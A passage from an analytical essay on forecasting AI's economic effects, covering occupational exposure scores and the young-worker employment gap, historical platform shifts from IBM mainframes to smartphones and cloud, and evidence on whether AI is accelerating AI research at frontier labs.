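Hospitals used more computers for records and billing, and people learned languages on their phones, but patients and students mostly went to the same hospitals and schools as before. Lee blamed Silicon Valley's habit of underestimating the physical world. Books, music, films and photographs had changed quickly because companies could deliver them as data, but hospitals cannot deliver operations that way. People also like to deal with other people, and many students had hated learning over Zoom during the pandemic.

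Rules are another obstacle, which a forecaster can miss by looking only at the technology. Christensen, for example, faulted established law schools for their weak response to online teaching. But King and Baatartogtokh point out that the American Bar Association limited how many hours a school could teach online without losing its accreditation.

Fifteen years after Andreessen's essay, start-ups have not displaced hospitals or schools. The economist Brad DeLong, who recommended Lee's article again in 2026, wrote that software had taken a large and important slice of the world, "but still a slice". So far, Andreessen has been wrong about who would win in these two industries. Counting start-ups is a poor way to measure how much the industries changed, though, because it leaves out what hospitals and schools did with software themselves. A hospital can use software to run its wards better,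 for example, which benefits patients without a start-up taking over.

Lee expected AI to follow the same pattern, with its largest effects on work with information. He thought most companies would respond to faster programming by producing more software, not by cutting engineers. He also doubted a list by the computer scientist Ed Felten and two colleagues that ranked occupations by how well AI could perform the abilities each required. Telemarketers ranked first and judges were near the top, but Lee could not imagine the public accepting an AI judge.

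### Exposure scores

Rankings like Felten's apply the general-purpose method to jobs. The best known is in *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published in March 2023. They used a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 then classified each task by whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for it, with no loss of quality.

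The raters separated tasks that a language model could speed up by itself, tasks it could speed up only with additional software built around it, and tasks it could not speed up this much either way. The measure later researchers have used most, beta, gives full weight to the first group and half weight to the second. Suppose a language model could speed up three of a job's ten equally important tasks by itself and four more with extra software. The job's score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The exposed share of the job would be 0.3 if nobody ever built the software and 0.7 if everyone had it.

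Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that around 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. Writers, tax preparers and mathematicians were among the most exposed, while dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics had no exposed tasks. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, whereas earlier automation had often threatened routine work.

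The scores were mainly a forecast of which jobs AI could affect. Eloundou and her colleagues did not predict how soon firms would adopt AI, or whether it would help workers or replace them. If a task took half the time, a firm could employ half as many people on it or sell twice as much of the result. Many people nevertheless read the scores as a list of jobs at risk.

### What happened to employment

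*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares these scores with American payroll records from the company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If 100 young people had worked in each set of jobs at the start, there would now be 89 in the exposed jobs, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the others. This is how Brynjolfsson and colleagues arrive at their headline figure. Older workers had no comparable gap.

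The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others, so anyone tracking only layoffs would have missed the change. The exposure scores did not predict it either, because they describe jobs and do not account for workers' ages.

Even for young workers, the exposure scores do not reliably predict employment in a particular occupation. Early-career employment rose in about 30 per cent of the most exposed occupations and did not rise in about 40 per cent of the least exposed.

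Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked occupations by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for tasks from each one. The results closely matched those from the 2023 scores, which suggests that the raters had guessed fairly well where people would use AI. But when the researchers entered total use, automating use and complementary use into one calculation, only automating use was associated with a significant fall in employment among the youngest workers. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work, but exposure scores do not distinguish between the two kinds of occupation.

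It is much harder to show that AI caused the gap. Young people in exposed jobs may have done badly for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or the end of the boom in remote work. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after allowing for some of these factors. It uses firms that appear in the payroll data continuously from January 2018.

| What the calculation allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
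|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the remaining gap is small enough compared with its standard error that it could be zero. AI could still be contributing to the gap. It may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers also found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree. The table does not show which explanation is right.

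Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI explanation flawed in January, responding to an earlier version of the paper. One difficulty is that exposed and less exposed occupations were moving apart before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but reply that the exposed occupations were roughly back to their old position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By their measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent in June 2026.

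The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. These include both industries that Andreessen named, so the payroll data are especially uncertain evidence of AI's effects there.

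Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the country's central bank, they report that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from employment elsewhere. Finding a similar pattern in two countries with very different employment laws makes it less likely that the American result is a quirk of one company's data. However, both studies compare occupations, so they could be wrong about the cause in the same way.

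So far, the scores have been better than many similar forecasts at predicting which jobs would change, although the change has mainly affected people trying to enter those jobs. The scores are little help in predicting how much jobs will change or how soon. In June 2026, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms' adoption was still modest.

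A survey by the French central bank helps explain how AI adoption can be both widespread and modest. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI early in the year, including those only experimenting with it. Of the firms that used it, 31 per cent had seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all the firms surveyed. When asked what mainly stopped them from using AI more, 38 per cent of firms cited a lack of uses.

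## The successive waves of computing

Many forecasters compare a new form of computing with the previous one rather than with engines or cars. They might expect AI to spread as smartphones did, or to weaken today's leading firms as the personal computer weakened IBM. This requires a list of earlier waves, and the lists differ. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *AI eats the world*, lists mainframes, personal computers, the web, smartphones and generative AI, and says a "platform shift" happens every 10 to 15 years. The legal scholar Randal Picker, in *The Arc of Monopoly*, instead sees three great arcs: semiconductors, wireless access everywhere, and the internet as a platform.

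Evans's interval roughly fits the past. IBM announced its System/360 mainframes in 1964 and its personal computer in 1981. Netscape released its browser in 1994, Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The gaps are 17, 13, 13 and 15 years. But dating the personal computer from the Apple II in 1977 changes them to 13, 17, 13 and 15, and adding the minicomputer, which Evans leaves out, gives shorter gaps. Five dates chosen with hindsight are a poor basis for predicting when the next wave will come.

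The count also affects forecasts of delay, because users may have to reorganize again for a new general-purpose technology but less so for a later stage of an old one.

### One technology or several?

Three questions help decide whether a wave is new. Does it supply a new generic function, or the old one more cheaply? Does it reach new users? Do those users need new complementary investment? Some of the answers in this table are debatable.

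| Wave | New generic function? | New users? | New complementary investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | Yes, electronic binary logic | Large firms and governments | Yes: computer departments, custom software |
| Minicomputer | No | Laboratories, engineers, later smaller firms | Some: new software, often from independent suppliers |
| Personal computer | No | Office workers and households | Yes: packaged software, training |
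| Internet | Yes, sending any kind of data between any two computers | Households that had no earlier reason to own a computer | Yes: cables, websites, online payment |
| Mobile and cloud | Doubtful | People who never owned a PC, firms that could not afford servers | Yes: mobile networks, data centres, apps |

There were two general-purpose technologies before AI, computing and the internet, if each must provide a new function, and five if reaching new users is enough. Mobile is the hardest to classify because a phone mostly does what a networked PC did, but it can also detect its location, which taxi apps depend on.

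Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, treat computing as one "broad technological opportunity", an area in which many firms can invent useful things at reasonable cost. Within it they count several general-purpose technologies, each built around the needs of a different group of users. IBM's mainframes served large companies and DEC's minicomputers served laboratories, though both drew on the same electronics. Bresnahan and Yin also count technologies as one if people always use them together. By that rule, mobile and cloud count as one technology wherever a phone app keeps its data in a distant data centre.

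The internal combustion engine went through steps of its own.

| Step | New generic function? | New users? | New complementary investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engine, 1860s | No, rotary motion in smaller units | Small workshops | Little, because towns already had gas pipes |
| Vehicle engine, 1880s | No | Drivers, hauliers, farmers | Yes: better roads, filling stations, garages |
| Aircraft engine, 1900s | No, the shaft turned a propeller | Armed forces, later airlines | Yes: airfields, pilot training |
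| Jet engine, 1940s | Yes, thrust from a stream of hot gas | Mostly the same | Yes: longer runways, new aircraft designs |

Jet engines have no pistons, so some people would not count them as the same technology. They were the only step that clearly added a new function, but they sold mainly to existing customers. Among the leading makers of piston engines for aircraft, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce became major makers of jets, while Curtiss-Wright did not. General Electric, which already had experience with turbines, joined the leaders. The move from workshops to vehicles added no new function but changed far more of daily life than jets did.

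A forecaster therefore doesn't need a single count of the waves. When a wave brings a new function, the forecaster has reason to look for uses that nobody has thought of. A delay is more likely when the wave needs new complementary investment. New users matter most for predicting which firms will lead, because the next leader in computing has often started with customers the old leader didn't serve.

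### What engines lacked

A platform is a shared base of compatible parts on which other firms and users build applications. *Mobile Computing*, a 2014 paper by Bresnahan and Greenstein, says that all modern computing and communications industries are organized around platforms. The Windows operating system is one example. The more people use Windows, the more programs developers write for it, and the more programs there are, the more people choose Windows. Economists call this a network effect.

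Engines had only weak versions of it. Filling stations multiplied as more people drove. Tractor makers agreed on a standard speed and size for the power take-off, so a farmer could tow another company's machine. But a driver who replaced a Ford with a Chevrolet could use the same petrol and roads, while a company that replaced its IBM mainframe with a rival design might have to rewrite all its programs.

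Engine makers could block competitors with patents. Otto held one on the four-stroke engine until a German court cancelled it in 1886. But patents expire on a known date, while a network effect can protect a firm as long as its users and developers stay.

This protection can be strong. Suppose an old computer is worth $100 to any buyer before counting software, and accountants also have $200 worth of programs that run only on it. A rival sells a better computer at the same price, worth $150 before counting software, but it runs none of those programs. Accountants keep the old one because it is worth $300 to them. The new computer would be worth $350 to them if everyone switched and developers rewrote the programs, but no accountant gains by switching first.

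Engineers who write their own software have no such programs to lose, so they buy the new computer at once. Their money pays for improvements. If these raise the computer's value above $300, accountants will switch even without their old programs, and developers will have a reason to write new ones. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, call this route "indirect entry". They studied thirty years of the industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms rather than firms. Young platforms started in new parts of the market and later challenged the established ones.

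Christensen's disk drives took a similar route, but indirect entry doesn't require the established firm to ignore the new technology, because the barrier is how difficult or expensive it is for customers to leave. The new platform doesn't have to be worse or cheaper than the old one, but it needs a separate group of buyers large enough to pay for improvements, and technology similar enough that those improvements are also useful to the old platform's customers.

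### IBM and the long way round

Bresnahan and Yin trace this process through the history of business computing. In the early years, IBM competed with other office equipment firms, electronics companies such as General Electric and RCA, and new firms such as Eckert-Mauchly. IBM won largely because its sales and service staff helped customers work out what to do with a computer, and because it learned from them what to build next. Customers then gained from sharing one standard.

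By the 1970s many of IBM's customers were complaining. The company was slow to bring out new technology, partly for the good reason that it did not want to break their existing programs. Its machines also came with so much service that smaller firms could not afford them. Yet companies that tried to sell rival mainframes to the same customers mostly failed. The most successful copied IBM's hardware, which left IBM in control of the standard.

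Bresnahan and Yin call a position like IBM's a growth bottleneck. Other firms had better technology but could not get it to the customers who would have gained most from it, so they sold to others. DEC sold minicomputers to scientists and engineers, then introduced a larger range, the VAX, for smaller firms and divisions of big ones. Oracle sold a relational database, a more flexible way to store and search records, before IBM did. Buyers could combine one company's hardware with another's software, so each part improved separately. By the 1990s these machines were good enough for IBM's main customers. The process took about twenty years, and IBM was still the world's most profitable company for most of the 1980s.

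Bresnahan and Yin believe that this competition, not the internet, caused the American productivity surge of the late 1990s. They point out that firms had not yet installed enough equipment for buying and selling online to explain the surge. This is a good argument against crediting the internet, but it doesn't show that the end of IBM's dominance caused the surge. A good part of the measured gain came from making computers. Companies in western Europe could also buy the new servers, yet productivity growth in much of the region slowed after 1995. Bresnahan and Yin plausibly explain which computers firms bought, but they don't estimate how much productivity would have grown if IBM had stayed dominant.

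### Microsoft, and some forecasts from 2010

Personal computers followed the same sequence up to a point. For about fifteen years, leading products regularly lost their positions. VisiCorp's spreadsheet gave way to Lotus's, and WordStar to WordPerfect. IBM lost control of its own PC. No firm controlled enough of the machine to keep competitors out. In the 1990s Microsoft gained that control through Windows, Office and its browser, Internet Explorer. Andy Grove, the head of Intel, which made the processors, said his company "basically caved" in one dispute with Microsoft.

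Microsoft could have used the browser to build a new platform. Some of its staff argued for this, but those who wanted to keep Windows at the centre won. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, note that dominant firms often fail to dominate the next technological era, although they have every incentive to try. Diseconomies of scope arise when one company runs two businesses less well than two separate companies would. IBM had this problem with its PC, because PC buyers and mainframe buyers wanted different things from the company.

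In 2010 Bresnahan and Yin expected any serious challenge to Microsoft in office computing to come from consumer products such as search, social networks and smartphones, though they said it had barely begun.

They wrote that it was too late for anyone but Microsoft to produce a dominant browser. Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer within about two years, and in 2020 Microsoft rebuilt its own browser on Google's code. The prediction was badly wrong, but the outcome supports their theory, since Google had built up its business in search, outside Microsoft's reach.

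They also thought that a direct attempt to replace the PC with cloud computing would fail, and that Microsoft would probably adopt the best ideas. They were largely right. Most office workers still use a PC, and Microsoft became one of the largest cloud companies. But Amazon became larger through another indirect entry, selling first to start-ups that could not afford their own servers.

Their warning about imitation has also held up. A firm that controls a platform can let others try new products and then copy the ones that work. Slack, a workplace chat program, began as a tool that a games company made for its own staff. Microsoft responded with Teams and included it in its Office subscriptions.

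The theory was useful for deciding where to look for challengers, but it was poor at predicting how soon they would succeed. Christensen's theory had the same weakness with hydraulic excavators.

### Why BlackBerry could not follow the iPhone

Bresnahan and Greenstein's paper on mobile computing explains why the owner of a successful platform finds it hard to change. A platform needs coordination, so that its parts and programs work together, and exploration, in which many firms try different things to find out what customers want. A single firm in control is good at coordination but usually bad at exploration. This trade-off matters most when new technology gives everyone a reason to reconsider.

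Research in Motion made the BlackBerry, the leading smartphone for business users, with a small keyboard and secure email. When Apple released a phone for consumers, Research in Motion responded with new phones and an app store. It had capable managers and enough parts. But it was known for giving companies what they wanted, and its developers were committed to doing so. Bresnahan and Greenstein think this made it hard to also serve consumers.

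Apple and Google then succeeded with nearly opposite rules. Apple required its approval for every app and took a share of the revenue. Google let phone makers alter its Android system and let developers sell their apps anywhere. This led to incompatible versions of Android, but also to products that Google had not planned, such as Amazon's Kindle tablets. Firms that sold engines rarely had to choose how much control to keep over how customers used them, so the history of engines is little help in predicting which set of rules will be more successful.

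### Has the succession ended?

Evans (2020) argued in *How to lose a monopoly* that today's leaders would lose their dominance as IBM and Microsoft had. A week or two later, Ben Thompson quoted him at length in *The End of the Beginning* but drew the opposite conclusion from this history.

Thompson compared computing with the American car industry. Duryea, the first American car maker, started in 1895, and 34 others followed within five years. Another 233 started in the first decade of the twentieth century and 168 in the second. The numbers then fell, and none started in the 1980s. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the market until imports arrived in the 1970s. Thompson dates their dominance to 1920, but Chrysler was founded in 1925. The car's greatest effects on society, such as suburbs and large out-of-town shops, came mainly after the industry had stabilised. Thompson suggested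 that Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google might be the equivalent of the three big car makers, with most of computing's effects still to come.

Thompson supported the comparison with an argument about how people get access to computers. Mainframe users handed over punched cards and waited their turn. PC users had their own machine but had to go to a desk. With phones and the cloud, people can use their programs and data anywhere at any time. Thompson saw these as steps along a single range, with computing now at the end of it. He thought there might be no further shift, and that any new devices, such as smart glasses, would be extensions of the phone, with existing firms best placed to sell them.

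Evans distinguished wealth from power. IBM's customers had more than ten times as much mainframe capacity in 2020 as in 2000, but nobody in technology was afraid of IBM any more. Microsoft's PC business also grew after the web arrived, from perhaps 100 million PCs in use in 1995 to 1.5 billion, because people bought PCs to get online. But both firms lost the ability to make the rest of the industry follow them. Competitors bypassed their defences by meeting the same needs differently or creating new ones.

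Evans doubted the claim that competition law caused Microsoft's decline, at least for phones. The main cases ended in 2001 and did not deal with phones. Microsoft had been working on mobile devices since 1996, so it had not ignored them. Nokia, Palm and Research in Motion also failed, though they had no such legal trouble. All of them had designed their systems for the hardware and networks of about 2000, and they had to start again to compete with the iPhone.

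Both arguments rest on very few cases. Evans relied on two firms that lost their dominance, and Thompson on one industry in one country. Even that industry was less closed than it appears in Thompson's count, which leaves out motorcycle makers and foreign firms. Honda was both, and it sold motorcycles to Americans before it sold them cars, which looks a lot like indirect entry.

Thompson's comparison also has the usual weakness of comparisons with a single product. In 1925, someone counting car makers could have correctly predicted that few new ones would succeed. But that year Frederick Rentschler founded Pratt & Whitney Aircraft, which became one of the world's largest makers of aircraft engines. The engine was spreading to aviation even as the car industry settled down. A forecaster who compared computing with the engine would have accepted that phones and cloud services might have settled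 leaders, but would still have asked what else cheap computation could be used for.

### Generative AI as a test

ChatGPT appeared less than three years after Thompson's essay. When he wrote it, Anthropic did not yet exist and OpenAI was known mainly to people who followed AI research. Both are now leading AI developers. Evans was right on this point, though Thompson had only said that there might be no further shift.

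Thompson's mistake came from measuring computing by where and when people could use a computer. Little was left to gain by that measure, but generative AI mostly changed what computers could do and how people could instruct them, and people used it on the phones they already had.

His view that existing firms would keep an advantage has proved more accurate. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic. Anthropic runs its models partly on chips that Google and Amazon designed, whereas DEC never had to rent its computers from IBM. In the blog post *Market Reorganization, Not 'Platform Shift'*, Shekhawat accepts Evans's evidence that investment and invention are moving to AI, but argues that existing platforms are growing stronger by adding AI.

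Evans does not assume that the newcomers will take over. In February, Evans (2026) wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that OpenAI had no clear competitive lead, no unique technology, and no network effect to keep its very large number of users. He added that the established firms had matched its models and could offer their own through products that people already used.

If Evans is right about network effects, a language model is in one respect more like an engine than like Windows, because a company can replace one supplier's model with another's, much as a tractor maker could change its engine supplier. The company does have to test its software again. We should then expect leadership to change hands more easily than it did when IBM and Microsoft led, unless a supplier finds a way to lock in its customers. Newcomers would win customers more easily, but would also have more trouble keeping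 them.

### An engine or an electricity grid?

Unlike an engine, which normally sits where its owner needs the power, cloud computing runs in a distant data centre. Customers rent it and receive the results over the internet, as households receive electricity over the grid.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is a large technical system, the term historians of technology use for railways, telecommunications and electricity supply. Such systems are networks of equipment and organizations that are spread over a wide area and have to work together. AI combines algorithms, computing hardware and data, and builds on the existing telecommunications and internet networks. Much of their description fits the internet and the cloud at least as well as it fits AI.

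One of their measures, the load factor, helps explain why the cloud spread. It is average output divided by peak output over a given period. Suppose ten firms each need 100 servers for one busy hour a day and 10 servers the rest of the time. If each buys its own, they need 1,000 servers between them and use an average of 137.5, so the load factor is about 14 per cent. If they share a data centre and their busy hours never coincide, they need only 190 servers, because one firm uses 100 while the other nine use 10 each. The load factor rises to 72 per cent. If all the busy hours coincide, they still need 1,000. Tractors are hard to share because neighbouring farmers tend to need them in the same week, and because they have to be in the field.

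A forecaster who thinks of computing as a grid will also look for what Vannuccini and Prytkova call a reverse salient, a part of the system that has fallen behind and holds back the rest. For example, better chips do little good if a data centre has no electricity to run them. Mature systems also have momentum, meaning that they are hard to redirect because so many people and firms depend on them. A cloud customer depends on what the network's owners build, while an engine buyer in 1900 could ignore most other engine buyers.

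The comparison with a grid has limits too. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so a factory can change supplier without changing its machines. Cloud services differ from one company to another, and a customer who switches may have to move large amounts of data and rewrite software. A Microsoft employee quoted by Bresnahan and Greenstein described the internet, by contrast, as "a platform that nobody controls and anybody can enhance." Cloud companies can therefore control the kind of bottleneck that IBM did, even though their customers reach them over an open network.

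Vannuccini and Prytkova go further and say that AI is not a general-purpose technology. Part of their evidence was that few firms used it. In an American survey covering 2017, only 2.8 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning. The French central bank's survey shows that this evidence is out of date, even allowing for differences in the firms and technologies covered. Vannuccini and Prytkova also distinguish a large system from a general-purpose technology, which they regard as a single component. But Bekar and his co-authors count the whole of electricity supply, including dynamos and wires, as one general-purpose technology. On that view, the cloud can be both a large system and a general-purpose technology.

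Their account of delay is more useful because forecasters can check it. They expect users to cause most of the delay with an ordinary general-purpose technology, but suppliers to cause most of it with AI, because developers first have to obtain data, hardware and skilled staff. Electrification had both kinds of delay, as factory owners waited for cheap power and then had to rebuild. In the French survey, firms most often named a lack of uses as the obstacle to AI, which suggests that the delay comes from users.

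## Artificial intelligence as the latest wave

Firms that lack uses for AI could ask a language model for ideas and have it write some of the software they need. An internal combustion engine could drive a lathe that made parts for other engines, but people had to think of new uses for the engine, such as powering farm implements through a tractor's power take-off.

This difference is the basis of the main challenge to forecasting AI from engines or earlier computers:

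1. Engines changed an industry only as people invented uses for them there.
2. That inventing set the pace of change.
3. AI can now do part of the inventing.
4. Past delays may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

Somebody had to invent the uses, but invention may not have set the pace. The Farmall solved the tractor's main design problem in 1924, yet about 77 per cent of American farms still had no tractor in 1940. Most of those farmers were probably not waiting for another invention, since many had horses that still worked or too little land to make full use of a tractor. Factory owners had to wait for cheap electricity, and Fiszbein and colleagues found that they reorganized quickly once they had it. Aviation is a much better example of invention setting the pace. Nearly a century passed between Cayley's glider and the Wright brothers' flight, largely because nobody had a light enough engine.

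Inventing therefore seems to have held back new products more than it held back the replacement of old equipment. How much AI could shorten a delay depends on how much of the delay people spent inventing:

new delay = old delay × (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the delay spent on inventing, and k is how many times faster AI makes it. Suppose a technology would take 40 years to spread and AI makes inventing ten times as fast. If inventing is a quarter of the delay, the delay falls only to 31 years. If it is three-quarters, the delay falls to 13. Even instant invention would leave 30 years in the first case and 10 in the second. AI could also shorten the rest of the delay, for example by writing a firm's new software, but it can't make a hospital's building lease expire sooner.

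### From hybrid corn to deep learning

Long before modern AI, economists had a name for inventions that help people invent. Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) explains that before hybrid corn, breeders had concentrated on self-fertilization, which produced more and more specialized natural varieties. Once they understood why crosses between different lines grew more vigorously, they could use the same procedure to breed a variety for almost any locality, and they later applied it to other crops.

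Cockburn and colleagues distinguish this from being general-purpose. A research tool can change how people invent and still matter in only one field.

| Research tool | Changes how people invent? | Useful across most of the economy? |
|---|---|---|
| New materials for drug research | No, they improve an existing process | No |
| Mice genetically engineered for medical research | Yes | No |
| Hybrid breeding | Yes | No, mainly in farming |
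| Digital computing | Yes | Yes |
| Deep learning | Probably | Probably |

They expected deep learning to have both properties because researchers in many fields have to classify things or predict results. Their example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active, so that chemists could test the promising ones first. They thought industrial robots were much less important for research, because a robot built for a narrow task may replace workers without changing how people invent things.

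The evidence came from papers and patents published between 1990 and 2015. After 2009, publications on machine learning shifted rapidly towards applications. This shift is a good sign that people in other fields found the method useful, but it doesn't show that they discovered more with it. When the chapter appeared, no drug found with the method had reached the market.

They also thought the benefits might spread slowly, because a machine-learning system needs large amounts of detailed data as well as an algorithm. Even if everyone can read about the algorithm, a firm that collects the data first may keep it private and stay ahead. Building a better tractor, by contrast, did not require private data about rotary motion. At the time, though, many new firms were still entering most of the fields they examined.

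A method of inventing can greatly speed up research without doing much for the people who have to put the results to use. Computers, for example, helped engineers design aircraft, chips and better computers for decades, but offices still took years to reorganize around them.

### AI research by AI

AI companies are a natural place to look for faster invention, since they have the newest models and know how to use them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their abilities by the length of the tasks they complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

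In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now 27 hours, measured on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to discount some of the early progress, but less of the recent progress, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length for longer tasks.

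More importantly, a computer can check most of these tasks automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the same November update included work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by rewarding answers that pass a check, but there is no quick check for a good research direction.

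This kind of training has achieved most in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so AI can clearly contribute to invention at the highest level.

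A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but a use for an engine has to be tested physically, as when a farmer drives a tractor through a field to find out whether it damages the crop. AI should speed up invention most where tests are cheap and quick, as they are for software and chip design, and least where each test takes a growing season or requires a clinical trial.

### Is research at the AI companies speeding up?

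The companies' own records conflict. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's October study of Anthropic. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

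Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in Decrypt, adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement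 a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The work may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for AI's help with parts of the research. The October report deserves more weight because Google had to state in it what had been measured.

AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much if the rest of the work remains a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa applied this reasoning to Anthropic, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Making coding ten times as fast would then make research only 1.8 times as fast, and even free, instant coding would only double its speed. If AI alone had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it would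 have to be speeding up more than half of the work, not just the coding.

OpenAI's figures also suggest uneven progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hoped to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than the growth in its researchers' use of AI. According to November figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

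The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks such figures discredit the popular forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates of how long a task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability. An extrapolation of METR's results gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times the figure OpenAI saw in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure Google saw (about 9 minutes). Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam had to estimate the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability, and he discusses the objections that the index may be unsuitable and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone. But these errors would have to be very large to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold.

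Within two weeks of each other, Naam and Mowshowitz compared AI progress with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, and reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam judged that it greatly overstated what AI could do. They can both be partly right, because Mowshowitz looked at how fast one company's models were improving, and Naam at how reliably two other companies' agents finished ordinary work. Reliability is probably the better guide to when other industries will feel the effects, since few firms can build a process around an agent that fails half the time.

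To consider whether the acceleration will continue, Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the cycle into three steps. Better models do more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. As an invented example, suppose a 10 per cent improvement in models leads, after all three steps, to a further 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent and so on. The improvements add up to about 17 per cent and the process fades. If the first 10 per cent led to another 12 per cent, each round would be larger than the last.

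Davidson thinks the middle step is the most likely to fail, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI workers can't make up for a shortage of chips with more thinking. The doubling at Anthropic persuaded him that this limit was not yet severe, though he thinks it could still become so. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosive acceleration would follow.

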